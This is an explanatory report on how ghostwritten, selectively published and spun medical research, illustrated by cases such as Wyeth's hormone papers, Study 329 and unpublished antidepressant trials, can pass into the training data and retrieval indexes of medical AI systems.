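# How biased and false medical literature reaches medical AI systems, and how it could be kept out

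## What is the medical evidence base, and how do AI systems use it?

Medical AI systems answer questions about diseases and treatments for doctors, nurses and patients. Each is built on a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to predict and produce text. Some systems answer from what the model learned in training, and others look up documents first. Both kinds depend on the medical literature, parts of which have long been distorted. Drug companies have paid hidden writers to draft papers that well-known doctors then signed, and have left unfavourable trials unpublished. Whether the same influence can reach an AI system's answers depends partly on how medical evidence is produced and how the model takes it in.

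### Trials, reviews and guidelines

The medical evidence base is the body of trials, reviews, guidelines and other published findings used to make medical decisions. It relies heavily on randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. In ordinary practice, doctors choose who gets each treatment. If they tend to give a new drug to fitter patients, those patients will do better whether or not the drug works. Random assignment spreads fit and frail patients about evenly across the groups, along with differences nobody thought to measure, so a large gap in outcomes probably comes from the treatment.

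Well-designed and well-run randomised trials provide the most reliable evidence on the benefits of treatment, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the commentary on a 30-item checklist for reporting trials that many journals endorse. Trials with inadequate methods tend to exaggerate treatment effects. One safeguard is the protocol, a plan in which investigators name the main outcome before they have any results, so that others can detect a later switch to a more flattering outcome.

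One trial rarely settles a question. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question that meets certain criteria, with both the criteria and the method set in advance, as Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues explain in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international non-profit that produces such reviews. Often the reviewers also pool the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which the more precise trials count for more. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) say a review takes 67 weeks on average, which partly explains why people want to automate the work.

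To write a guideline, a medical society or public body appoints a panel, which reads reviews of the evidence, weighs benefits against harms and recommends what doctors should do for a given kind of patient. Many panels also rate how much they trust the evidence, most often using a system called GRADE.

Few readers go through all of this. Most meet a study through its abstract, the summary of a few hundred words at the start of a paper. Abstracts are free to read, while full papers often are not, and the abstract may be the only part in a language the reader knows. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a reporting standard for reviews, mentions both problems. In a survey from 2000, US specialists in internal medicine said they read only the abstract of 63% of the articles they looked at. The figure is old and is taken from *An update on Uniform Resource Locator (URL) decay in MEDLINE abstracts* rather than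 from the survey itself, but the growth of the literature since then gives no reason to think that doctors now read more full papers.

This can do harm because abstracts don't always represent their papers faithfully. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) acknowledges in *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* that abstracts often contain information that differs from the text. Hopewell and colleagues add that abstracts frequently contain spin, wording that makes a result look better than the data warrant.

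Language models can also be limited to abstracts. Polzak and colleagues built a test for them from 100 Cochrane reviews, whose conclusions drew on 329 studies. The team could get the full text of only 114, so the models had to work from abstracts for the other 215. The team also discarded many of the conclusions it had hoped to use, most often because the abstracts left out the relevant outcome or gave no clear numbers for it, although reviewers could see those results in the full papers.

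### How a language model takes in text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect a corpus, which may include web pages, books and scientific papers, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a set of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each step, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

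That formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. It treats a sentence from an honest trial report the same way as one from a company's ghostwriter, and a claim on a thousand web pages changes the parameters far more often than a claim on one. Developers can filter the corpus or give some sources extra weight, but they have to choose to do so and know which sources deserve it. The finished model also contains no record linking a claim to the page it came from.

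Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training on examples that the developers choose, such as medical questions with good answers attached or pairs of answers that human raters have ranked. It adjusts the model's parameters in the same sort of small steps as the first round, so the people who write or rank the examples influence how the model answers.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works differently, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The operator splits a collection of documents into passages and stores them in an index. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then uses them to write an answer, often with citations.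 Because this method matches passages by subject, a bad study of a drug can rank as high as a good one when a user asks about that drug.

The retrieved documents need not all be research. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the patient-record system of a European university hospital that draws on patient data, hospital and regional documents, and medical literature. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all departments, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. OpenEvidence, the service discussed most below, also uses retrieval. It searches curated sources and cites them, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early tests of the service.

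When a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper, the operator of a retrieval index can delete or label its entry, and the next answer can then leave the paper out. The operator can check for retractions in PubMed, the US government's database of medical papers, which tags retracted ones. ICMJE tells authors to treat PubMed as the authority on retractions in the journals covered by MEDLINE, PubMed's core index. But somebody has to do the checking, and a review or web page that repeated the paper's finding stays in the index until somebody deals with that too.

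A trained model has no index entry for a paper that developers can correct or remove. They can fine-tune the model on corrected answers, or leave the paper out of the corpus for the next model. Without a correction of this kind, the model keeps what it learned. In most retrieval systems, the index is therefore easy to correct but the model that writes the answer is not, and it may still repeat the old claim after the index is updated.

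### From trial to answer

In an invented example, a company tests a new blood thinner against an older one in 20,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat, half on each drug. After two years, 300 patients on the older drug have had a stroke, compared with 200 on the new one. There have been 150 cases of serious bleeding on the older drug and 250 on the new one. So for every 100 patients who take the new drug instead of the older one, there is one fewer stroke and one more serious bleed. An AI system ought to report both effects to a doctor who asks about the drug.

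A company testing its own drug can shape the result before the first patient joins. It picks the comparison drug and its dose, which patients may enter, the length of the trial and the main outcome. If it sets the dose of the older drug too low, the new one will look better even if every reported number is accurate.

When the trial is written up as a paper, somebody decides which patients to count, how to treat missing data and which outcomes to put first. That person may be a writer whom the company pays but the paper does not name. Much of the checklist that Hopewell and colleagues explain covers these choices. Authors who follow it report the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial, any outcome that was not in the original plan, how many patients dropped out and why, and the harms in each group. They also report effects in both absolute and relative terms.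 In the example, the relative effect is a third fewer strokes and the absolute effect is one percentage point, and a marketing department would probably rather print the relative effect. The checklist depends on authors being candid, and it does not help with a trial that the company never publishes.

The abstract comes next, and it is short. It easily fits "reduced strokes by a third", but it may reduce the bleeding to a phrase about the drug being generally well tolerated, or leave it out.

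Reviewers and guideline panels have a chance to correct these distortions, because they are supposed to read the whole paper and look for unpublished data. But they can pool only the data they find. A panel also has to judge whether preventing one stroke is worth causing one bleed, and a member who takes fees from the company may lean further in its favor than other members would.

Then the finding spreads across the web. Journalists, hospitals, patient groups and the company's own staff retell it, mostly from the abstract or the press release. Peer review no longer applies, and almost anyone can put up a page. Some of those pages enter a training corpus or a search index. Developers and operators decide what to include, within the limits of what publishers will license. An outsider can try to influence the result by writing pages for the software to collect.

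In the last stage, the model writes the answer. It selects which facts to mention and how to phrase them, following standing instructions from the operator, who may also sell advertising space around the replies. The answer can leave out the bleeding even if every document before it was sound. The opposite case is more awkward. If an index stores a slanted abstract word for word and a model summarises it accurately, the answer will be slanted even though every step after the abstract was done honestly.

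The interference along this route comes in four kinds, and the same blood thinner can illustrate each:

- False content: a web page claims that the new drug causes no more bleeding than the old one.
- Selected content: the company publishes the stroke results and keeps the bleeding results in a drawer.
- Slanted wording: the abstract announces "a major advance in safe stroke prevention" above a table that shows the extra bleeds.
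- Paid placement: an advertisement for the drug appears beside an accurate answer about preventing strokes.

A fact-checker who compares statements with the data can catch false ones. Selected content would pass that check because each published statement is true, so the checker would also need to know what was left out. Readers can correct for slanted wording by relying on the results table rather than the adjectives. An advertisement may leave the text of the answer unchanged, so the relevant questions are whether readers can tell the ad from the answer and whether the ad sways them anyway.

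### How much clinicians rely on these systems

On October 15, 2026, the medical journal JAMA published the first large study of how clinicians use one of these services. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied OpenEvidence, which is free to health professionals and carries advertising. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 verified US clinicians asked it about 271 million questions, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian medical news report on the study. Physicians made up 58.4% of the users and asked 63.5% of the questions. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. In Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Jena contrasts this rapid growth with the slow adoption of electronic health records.

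The researchers had a language model sort 38.8 million of the questions by topic. Of the physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and patient management, 14.1% were about drug information and 13.9% were about diagnosis. If the sorted questions are typical, physicians alone asked some 57 million questions about treatment in two and a half years. Because companies have treatments to sell, a distorted literature would do the most damage in this area.

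Many of the people asking are poorly placed to notice an error. The share of physicians' questions that fell outside their own field ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty, and was highest in emergency medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that physicians within ten years of graduation used the service about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict.

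The habit extends beyond the single platform covered by the study. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of the 1,692 US physicians surveyed at the start of the year reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024.

The JAMA study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether they had any effect on patients. Three of its researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the company, as the Swiss physician Jeannot points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). Fierce Healthcare, in *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*, reports that the agreement covers all 13 of the network's journals. These ties matter less for a count of questions than they would for a judgment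 of quality, though any company would welcome the publication of such a count. Other researchers have tested the service's accuracy. OpenEvidence accused the team behind one evaluation, from June 2026, of an undisclosed conflict of interest, according to a news report in JMIR, a medical journal.

OpenEvidence shows its sources, which in principle lets a doctor catch a bad answer. But according to Jeannot, the JAMA editorial published with the study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the system has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient. Most of the doctors NBC News interviewed said they open the cited sources only when an answer surprises them, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. These doctors would not check a slanted answer that agrees with what they already believe, perhaps from having read the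 same abstract.

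## How did ghostwriting and hidden marketing change what doctors believed?

Doctors trust journal articles more than advertisements, and drug companies have long based marketing plans on that trust. In a 1997 plan for the drug company Wyeth, a firm called DesignWrite noted that clinicians rely heavily on journal articles for credible information about products, and it then supplied such articles.

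Outsiders know about such arrangements mainly because people sued, and their lawyers obtained emails, plans and invoices that the companies had expected to keep private. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a 2023 review of research on these files, found that most became public through litigation and that only a handful of products have records full enough to study in depth. These may be the worst cases, or they may just be the ones that led to lawsuits.

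### How publication planning works

In publication planning, a company schedules papers, authors and journals to help sell a product. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) reconstructs the process from about 1,500 documents on Wyeth's hormone pills. Fugh-Berman had seen the files as a paid expert witness in lawsuits over the pills, but nobody paid for the article.

The company's marketing staff first decide what they want doctors to believe, then compare that message with what the published studies support. Where the studies fall short, a review article can help, because it needs no new data. One set of slides in the Wyeth files listed the steps as "Identify data gaps" and "Fill the gap with review papers".

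At DesignWrite, a staff writer wrote the first draft, sent it to Wyeth, and revised it to suit Wyeth's comments. The academic whose name would appear on the paper received the text only after Wyeth had approved it, and any comments from the academic went into a third draft. DesignWrite helped to submit the paper, and its writers answered the journal's peer reviewers. When one reviewer wanted to change a phrase about the "absence of a definitive causal relationship" between estrogen and breast cancer, the writers replied that the suggestion was "not justified".

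DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four papers reporting trials. A review cost $20,000 at first and later $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid the academics for signing. But they gained a publication, and McHenry (2010) points out in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* that academics advance their careers by publishing.

Some authors pushed back. Sandra Leiblum, a co-author on a review about sexuality after menopause, complained of "many factual errors" in the outline and refused to sign until DesignWrite made numerous changes. In general, though, the planners accepted revisions only if they left the marketing message intact.

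US law generally bars a company from promoting a drug for "off-label" uses, meaning uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, although doctors may prescribe for them. However, according to *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (2012), the FDA lets companies hand out peer-reviewed articles on off-label uses under certain conditions, chiefly that the information is not false or misleading. A company that hands out only its favourable findings may still meet that condition. After an article is published, sales representatives carry reprints (printed copies) to doctors' offices. Wyeth also planned to give at least seven ghostwritten publications to the physicians and pharmacists it employed to answer doctors' questions.

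Finally, other researchers cite the paper. Most of them have no tie to the company and no reason to suspect its involvement. The company doesn't pay for these citations, but they make the paper look established, which attracts more of them.

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) traces the idea behind this method to a 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, in which the author wrote that "Doubt is our product". The paper describes much the same sequence in the pesticide and drug industries: in-house research, hired writers, recruited academics and a respected journal, with concealment throughout.

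### Hormone therapy

Wyeth sold the estrogen pill Premarin, which the FDA first approved in 1942 for hot flashes, and Prempro, which adds a second hormone, a progestin. By the 1990s many doctors were prescribing such pills to healthy women, hoping to prevent heart disease, dementia and many other conditions. The case that hormones protected the heart rested largely on observational studies, which compared women who had chosen to take hormones with women who had not.

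Two randomised trials contradicted the belief that hormone therapy prevents heart disease. In 1998, the HERS trial found no benefit for women who already had heart disease. In 2002, the much larger Women's Health Initiative stopped its test of estrogen with progestin because of harm. The pills had failed to prevent heart disease and had raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke, though they reduced fractures.

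Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters on Wyeth's hormone products. In 2002 Wyeth's management asked for at least one favourable publication a month. The documents sometimes show how a message got from a meeting into print. At a planning meeting in June 2000, somebody suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter received a list of discussion points that included reasons to doubt that they do. The review published under Eden's name in 2003, the year after the big trial stopped, described the epidemiological results as "inconsistent".

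In April 2001 Wyeth and DesignWrite gathered experts in Philadelphia, gave them topics and key messages, and turned their slides into articles for a breast health supplement to the journal *Women's Health in Primary Care*. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as a continuing-education course. About 128,000 physicians received the supplement by post. Doctors could take a test on it, and for one question the answer that best fitted the text was that hormone use is associated with fewer deaths from all causes. The supplement acknowledged "an unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but didn't mention DesignWrite, so readers couldn't tell who had written it.

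This came to light because more than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers that developed during treatment with Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the case and persuaded the court to unseal the files. McHenry reports that the paper trail led to 18 medical journals.

Fugh-Berman thinks the ghostwritten articles "almost certainly" contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women without a medical need for them. That seems likely, but nobody has measured the articles' effect, and advertising, sales visits and honestly conducted observational studies also encouraged hormone use. There is slightly more evidence about what doctors believed. In *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues (2011) report that about half of US gynaecologists still distrusted the results of the Women's Health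 Initiative years later. They also found signs of a link between industry funding and the tone of opinion articles on hormone therapy.

But there were good reasons for some of that distrust. The women in the trial were 63 on average, older than most women who start hormones. Partly for that reason, the FDA moved in November 2025 to drop several of its strongest warnings on these products. Readers may not be able to tell from a published article whether Wyeth planned the doubts it raises or a doctor sincerely held them.

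### Rofecoxib and gabapentin

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had shown a higher risk of heart attack and stroke. Lawsuits again gave access to company files, including about 250 documents about authorship. Merck employees wrote up clinical trials, sometimes with a publishing company, then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For reviews, Merck's marketing staff planned the article, hired a company to write it and offered a fee to an academic, who was often the only named author.

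Readers were more likely to learn of Merck's involvement from trial papers on rofecoxib than from reviews. Of 24 published trial papers, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had taken its money. Doctors probably needed disclosure most in the reviews, since they often turn to them for advice on what to prescribe.

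These findings reached doctors in a 2008 JAMA article by Ross and colleagues, but not everyone accepted all of them. A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same database of court documents and confirmed some of the examples, but found nothing to support others. One accused author's name appeared in a single document, an unrelated grant request to a different company. The writer found no documents naming another accused author, and a psychiatry professor told *The New York Times* that the charge of ghostwriting was "simply false". The writer checked only a small fraction of the names, so the error rate is unknown. The general practice of ghostwriting looks well established, but anyone compiling a blacklist of ghostwritten papers would need to check each entry.

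The hidden marketing of gabapentin extended well beyond the journals. The FDA approved the drug in 1993 for certain epileptic seizures. HealthDay reports that by the mid-to-late 1990s doctors were widely prescribing it off-label for pain and psychiatric conditions. A whistleblower, David Franklin, sued, and in 2004 Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, settled and admitted to promoting the drug for unapproved uses.

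The case gave researchers about 8,000 pages of documents. *Narrative review* (2006), by Steinman and colleagues, describes how the company used advisory boards, consultants' meetings and accredited courses to deliver its messages, and encouraged "key customers" to take part in research. The company also used a large study to build market share, paid medical communication firms to develop articles, and planned to suppress unfavourable results. Steinman, who taught at UCSF, told the university (2006) that these were activities "that doctors commonly perceive as unbiased or scientific". The plaintiff had submitted most of the documents, so they may make the marketing look more coordinated than it was. Warner-Lambert's admission doesn't depend on which documents were selected, but it concerns the promotion and gives little evidence of how much the articles in particular changed prescribing.

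### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, in 275 adolescents with major depression. Each took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for the trial. The *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* published the results in 2001 under 22 names, with Martin Keller of Brown University listed first. The paper called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

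Neither of the two main outcomes in the trial's protocol favoured the drug. The authors emphasised other measures on which it did better. McHenry reports that a hired firm drafted the paper and that the company sent it to doctors who were prescribing the drug off-label. The authors have denied that the paper was ghostwritten.

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data to make paroxetine (Paxil) look safe and effective for depressed children. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges over several drugs. The charges included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, and the government also alleged that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the drug, the 2001 report of Study 329.

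*Restoring Study 329*, published in the BMJ in 2015, was the fullest check. A group working under the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative based its reanalysis on tens of thousands of pages of original trial documents. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The group also read the original case report forms, in which trial doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. It found adverse events with misleading labels, such as "mood lability" for suicidality, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*, a 2016 report that used the reanalysis as a case study.

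Doshi (2015) wrote in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* that the group concluded paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for depressed adolescents, the opposite of the 2001 paper's conclusion. The group was hardly neutral, since one of its members, Jon Jureidini, had spent years trying to get the paper retracted, and deciding how to relabel adverse events takes judgment. But the finding that the drug failed on the main outcomes did not depend on relabelling.

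When the reanalysis appeared in 2015, it could change little about how doctors prescribed paroxetine to young people, because the FDA had warned about that use more than a decade earlier, as Psychiatric News noted in *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*. Doctors who changed their prescribing before 2015 did so because of the FDA's warning, since the journal had not corrected or retracted the original paper.

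It stayed that way until September 30, 2025, when the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while editors investigate. The notice mentions "concerns that have been raised about the article" without naming any. Doshi called it "devoid of detail", according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then, other papers had cited the article 451 times, some approvingly.

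The critic in that headline is George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. Murgatroyd bought the article for $41.50 and sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law. The judge dismissed the suit on March 24, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), the judge decided the case on standing, the right to bring a case, and did not consider whether the paper is true. The judge found that Murgatroyd had bought the article for a book he was writing, and that a journal article is probably not a "consumer good" in any case. Murgatroyd may sue again on different grounds. When the court ruled, nearly 25 years after the article was published, the journal had still not announced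 the result of its own review.

### Claims that outgrew their source

A claim can also spread through citation without a ghostwriter. In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had reviewed the records of hospital patients. Of these patients, 11,882 had received at least one opioid. Porter and Jick found only four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. The letter included no follow-up after the patients went home and no information about long-term use.

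Other authors made the letter seem to show more than it did. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 later publications that cited it. Of these, 439 (72%) used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients who take opioids, and 491 (81%) didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of the 1980 letter rose considerably after Purdue Pharma introduced its long-acting opioid OxyContin in the mid-1990s. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges over misleading claims about the drug's risk of addiction.

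Nobody has shown that a company wrote the letter, and as far as anyone knows every sentence in it is accurate. Later authors distorted its meaning by leaving out the setting. Some doctors surely prescribed more freely because they believed addiction was rare, but citation counts can't separate the letter's effect from that of Purdue's sales force or of a sincere movement at the time to treat pain better.

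A review of the weedkiller glyphosate had both problems, hidden authorship and a long run of citations. In 2000 Williams, Kroes and Munro concluded in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate product, posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, lawsuits by cancer patients made public an email in which a Monsanto scientist proposed that the company write a new paper and outside experts "edit & sign their names so to speak". The scientist recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the 2000 review.

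*The Afterlife of a Ghost-Written Paper* (Kaurov and Oreskes, 2025) found that the review ranked among the top 0.1% of papers on glyphosate by citations, and that authors kept citing it after the email became public. The journal retracted it in late 2025. The editor's reasons included its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies and the apparent role of company employees who were not listed as authors. The retraction doesn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, and official bodies still disagree about that. But for 25 years, people on one side could cite the review as independent.

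### Payments, meals and prescribing

Besides supplying articles, companies send sales representatives who bring doctors lunch. Since 2013, US companies have had to report such gifts, so researchers can match them with prescriptions.

*Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared drug-company payments with prescribing for 279,669 physicians and four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who accepted a single meal connected with the promoted drug prescribed it more often, relative to alternatives in its class, than physicians who accepted none. Their odds of prescribing it were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and 118% higher for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Physicians who accepted more meals prescribed the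 promoted drugs at higher rates.

*Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis linked payments to doctors with more prescribing of the paying company's drugs. The other six had mixed results.

Doctors who accept meals from a drug company could prescribe more of its drug even if the meals had no effect. Companies choose whom to feed, and they have good reason to choose doctors who already prescribe their drug or treat many patients who might need it. Doctors who like a drug may also be more willing to attend a talk about it. Studies that follow the same doctor before and after a payment deal with part of this problem, since they cancel out fixed differences between doctors. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) used that approach in *Drug Firms' Payments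 and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* and found that prescribing of the drug rose after the payment. However, a representative might still time the visit to a doctor's growing interest, and nobody has assigned the meals at random to rule this out.

Even if meals from drug companies do change prescribing, the meal itself might not be the cause, because the doctor usually gets a sales talk with it and sometimes a reprint. *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* (2007) presents both the defense that sales representatives pass on useful information about drugs and the complaint that this information is unbalanced. Payments probably shift prescribing somewhat, since companies keep paying for them and the before-and-after results agree, but it is unclear how much of the shift comes from gratitude and how much from slanted reprints. Companies can also prompt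 doctors without sending a representative. An opioid maker, for example, paid the records company Practice Fusion for alerts inside doctors' software.

### The case for professional writers

Companies and medical writers object to treating every hired writer as a ghostwriter. Many researchers write slowly or badly, some never publish, and a trained writer knows the reporting checklists. Professional writers argued their side in the debate *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009). Many journals and editors' associations already accept help from professional writers if the paper acknowledges it.

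There is some evidence that medical writers improve papers. In *Professional Medical Writing Support and the Quality of Randomised Controlled Trial Reporting*, Gattrell, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) compared 110 trial reports that acknowledged a medical writer with 353 that did not. Of the papers with a writer, 39% fully reported at least half of 12 items from the CONSORT reporting checklist, against 21% of the others. Papers with a paid writer were probably better funded in other ways too, which might explain some of the gap. A paper can also meet every checklist item on harms and still open with a sentence that flatters the treatment.

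Whether it is enough to name a ghostwriter depends a good deal on who controls the data. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (2011) argues that naming the writer resolves most of the concern when an academic team runs the analysis and hires someone to write it up. But if the company holds the data and approves the text before the academic sees it, readers need to know more than the writer's name.

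Contributors also go unnamed for reasons other than marketing. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared the protocols of 44 trials that companies had started in Copenhagen with the resulting papers, and found at least one unnamed contributor in 33 of them (75%). Most of the unnamed contributors were statisticians. Omitting a statistician is a problem because it leaves nobody to answer for the analysis, but it isn't evidence that a marketing department wrote the paper.

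### What software sees in these papers

Study 329 would pass the filters of a medical AI system that accepted only established journals, preferred recognised experts and ranked heavily cited papers higher. So would the glyphosate review before its retraction. Both came from real journals and real academics, and both had hundreds of citations. Companies paid for these signals of quality, or got them free once other researchers began citing the work.

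Licensing articles from good journals can still let ghostwritten ones in. Fugh-Berman's list of ghostwritten reviews includes two from *Archives of Internal Medicine*, now called *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which is one of the 13 JAMA Network journals covered by OpenEvidence's agreement. One of them, from 2002, suggested starting hormones soon after menopause to guard against Alzheimer's disease. Later analyses of the Women's Health Initiative found more dementia among women taking hormones. If the agreement covers articles from 2002, the review is available to OpenEvidence's system, and a model couldn't tell from the wording who drafted it.

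A check for retractions would miss Study 329, because it has an expression of concern instead, which the operator would have to look for separately. The Porter and Jick letter, which now carries a warning from the journal about how others have used it, is harder to deal with because removing it from an index would leave behind the 439 publications that cited it as evidence that addiction is rare.

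## How can the record mislead when every published paper is real?

Doctors can get the wrong idea of a drug even when every paper names its real authors and reports real data. Trial results pass through three filters on their way into the literature, and each removes some of the bad news.

In selective publication, a trial in which the drug does badly is never published. In outcome switching, the drug fails on the main outcome named in the protocol, and the authors build the paper around another measure on which it did better, much as in Study 329. In spin, the paper reports the failed outcome correctly but concludes that the treatment looks promising. A reader needs the protocol as well as the paper to catch a switched outcome, and needs some other record that a trial took place to notice that it is missing.

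### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

The FDA has such records. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, and state in advance how it will analyse the results. It later submits results produced by those methods, along with raw data that FDA statisticians analyse themselves. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The records covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The team looked for a paper on each trial and, if it found none, asked the company.

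The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. (A trial could be questionable if, for example, the drug failed on its main outcome but did well on several secondary ones.) All but one of the 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as not positive. A doctor who read all 51 papers would have counted 48 positive trials, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

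Nine of the 11 misleading papers left out the failed main outcome, and the other two reported it after a better result. Few papers stated which outcome was the main one, so the team assumed it was whichever comparison came first in the results, as an ordinary reader probably would.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much larger the drugs' benefit looked in print. They used an effect size called Hedges's *g*, which is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 for all the trials together in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third larger. The journals overstated the effect of each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

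Using the FDA's numbers, the team got 0.37 for the trials that had reached print and 0.15 for the unpublished ones. The missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the inflation, and the other 0.04 or so comes from how the papers reported the trials they did cover.

Each of the 12 antidepressants still beat placebo when the team pooled its trials, though by less than the journals suggested. It is unclear who was responsible for the unpublished trials, since companies may not have submitted them or editors may have turned them down. The team excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in combined form. Trial size doesn't explain the pattern of publication, since the median was 146 patients in the unpublished trials and 153 in the published ones.

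Other fields have the same problem. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a narrative review, found examples involving around 50 treatments for 40 conditions, but because it is a collection of known cases, it gives little idea of how common the practice is.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published with the disappointing result plainly stated, up from 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap half as large as for the older drugs. The gap disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly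 approved, but those tend to be the doses that did well in trials.

Eight negative trials remained. Six had no paper, and five of those six had tested the same drug, vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals would have found two of vilazodone's seven trials, both positive. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint paper that pooled them and presented them as a success by highlighting results from a method of handling dropouts that was not the main planned one. For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial appeared in a form that matched the FDA's verdict. That looks like progress, but the comparison covers only four drugs, none of which reached the market after 2013.

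### Reboxetine and oseltamivir

The distortion for a single drug can be much worse than these averages. Pfizer sold the antidepressant reboxetine in Europe for about a decade before outsiders saw most of the data. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, obtained Pfizer's trial reports only after an intense public debate, according to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*.

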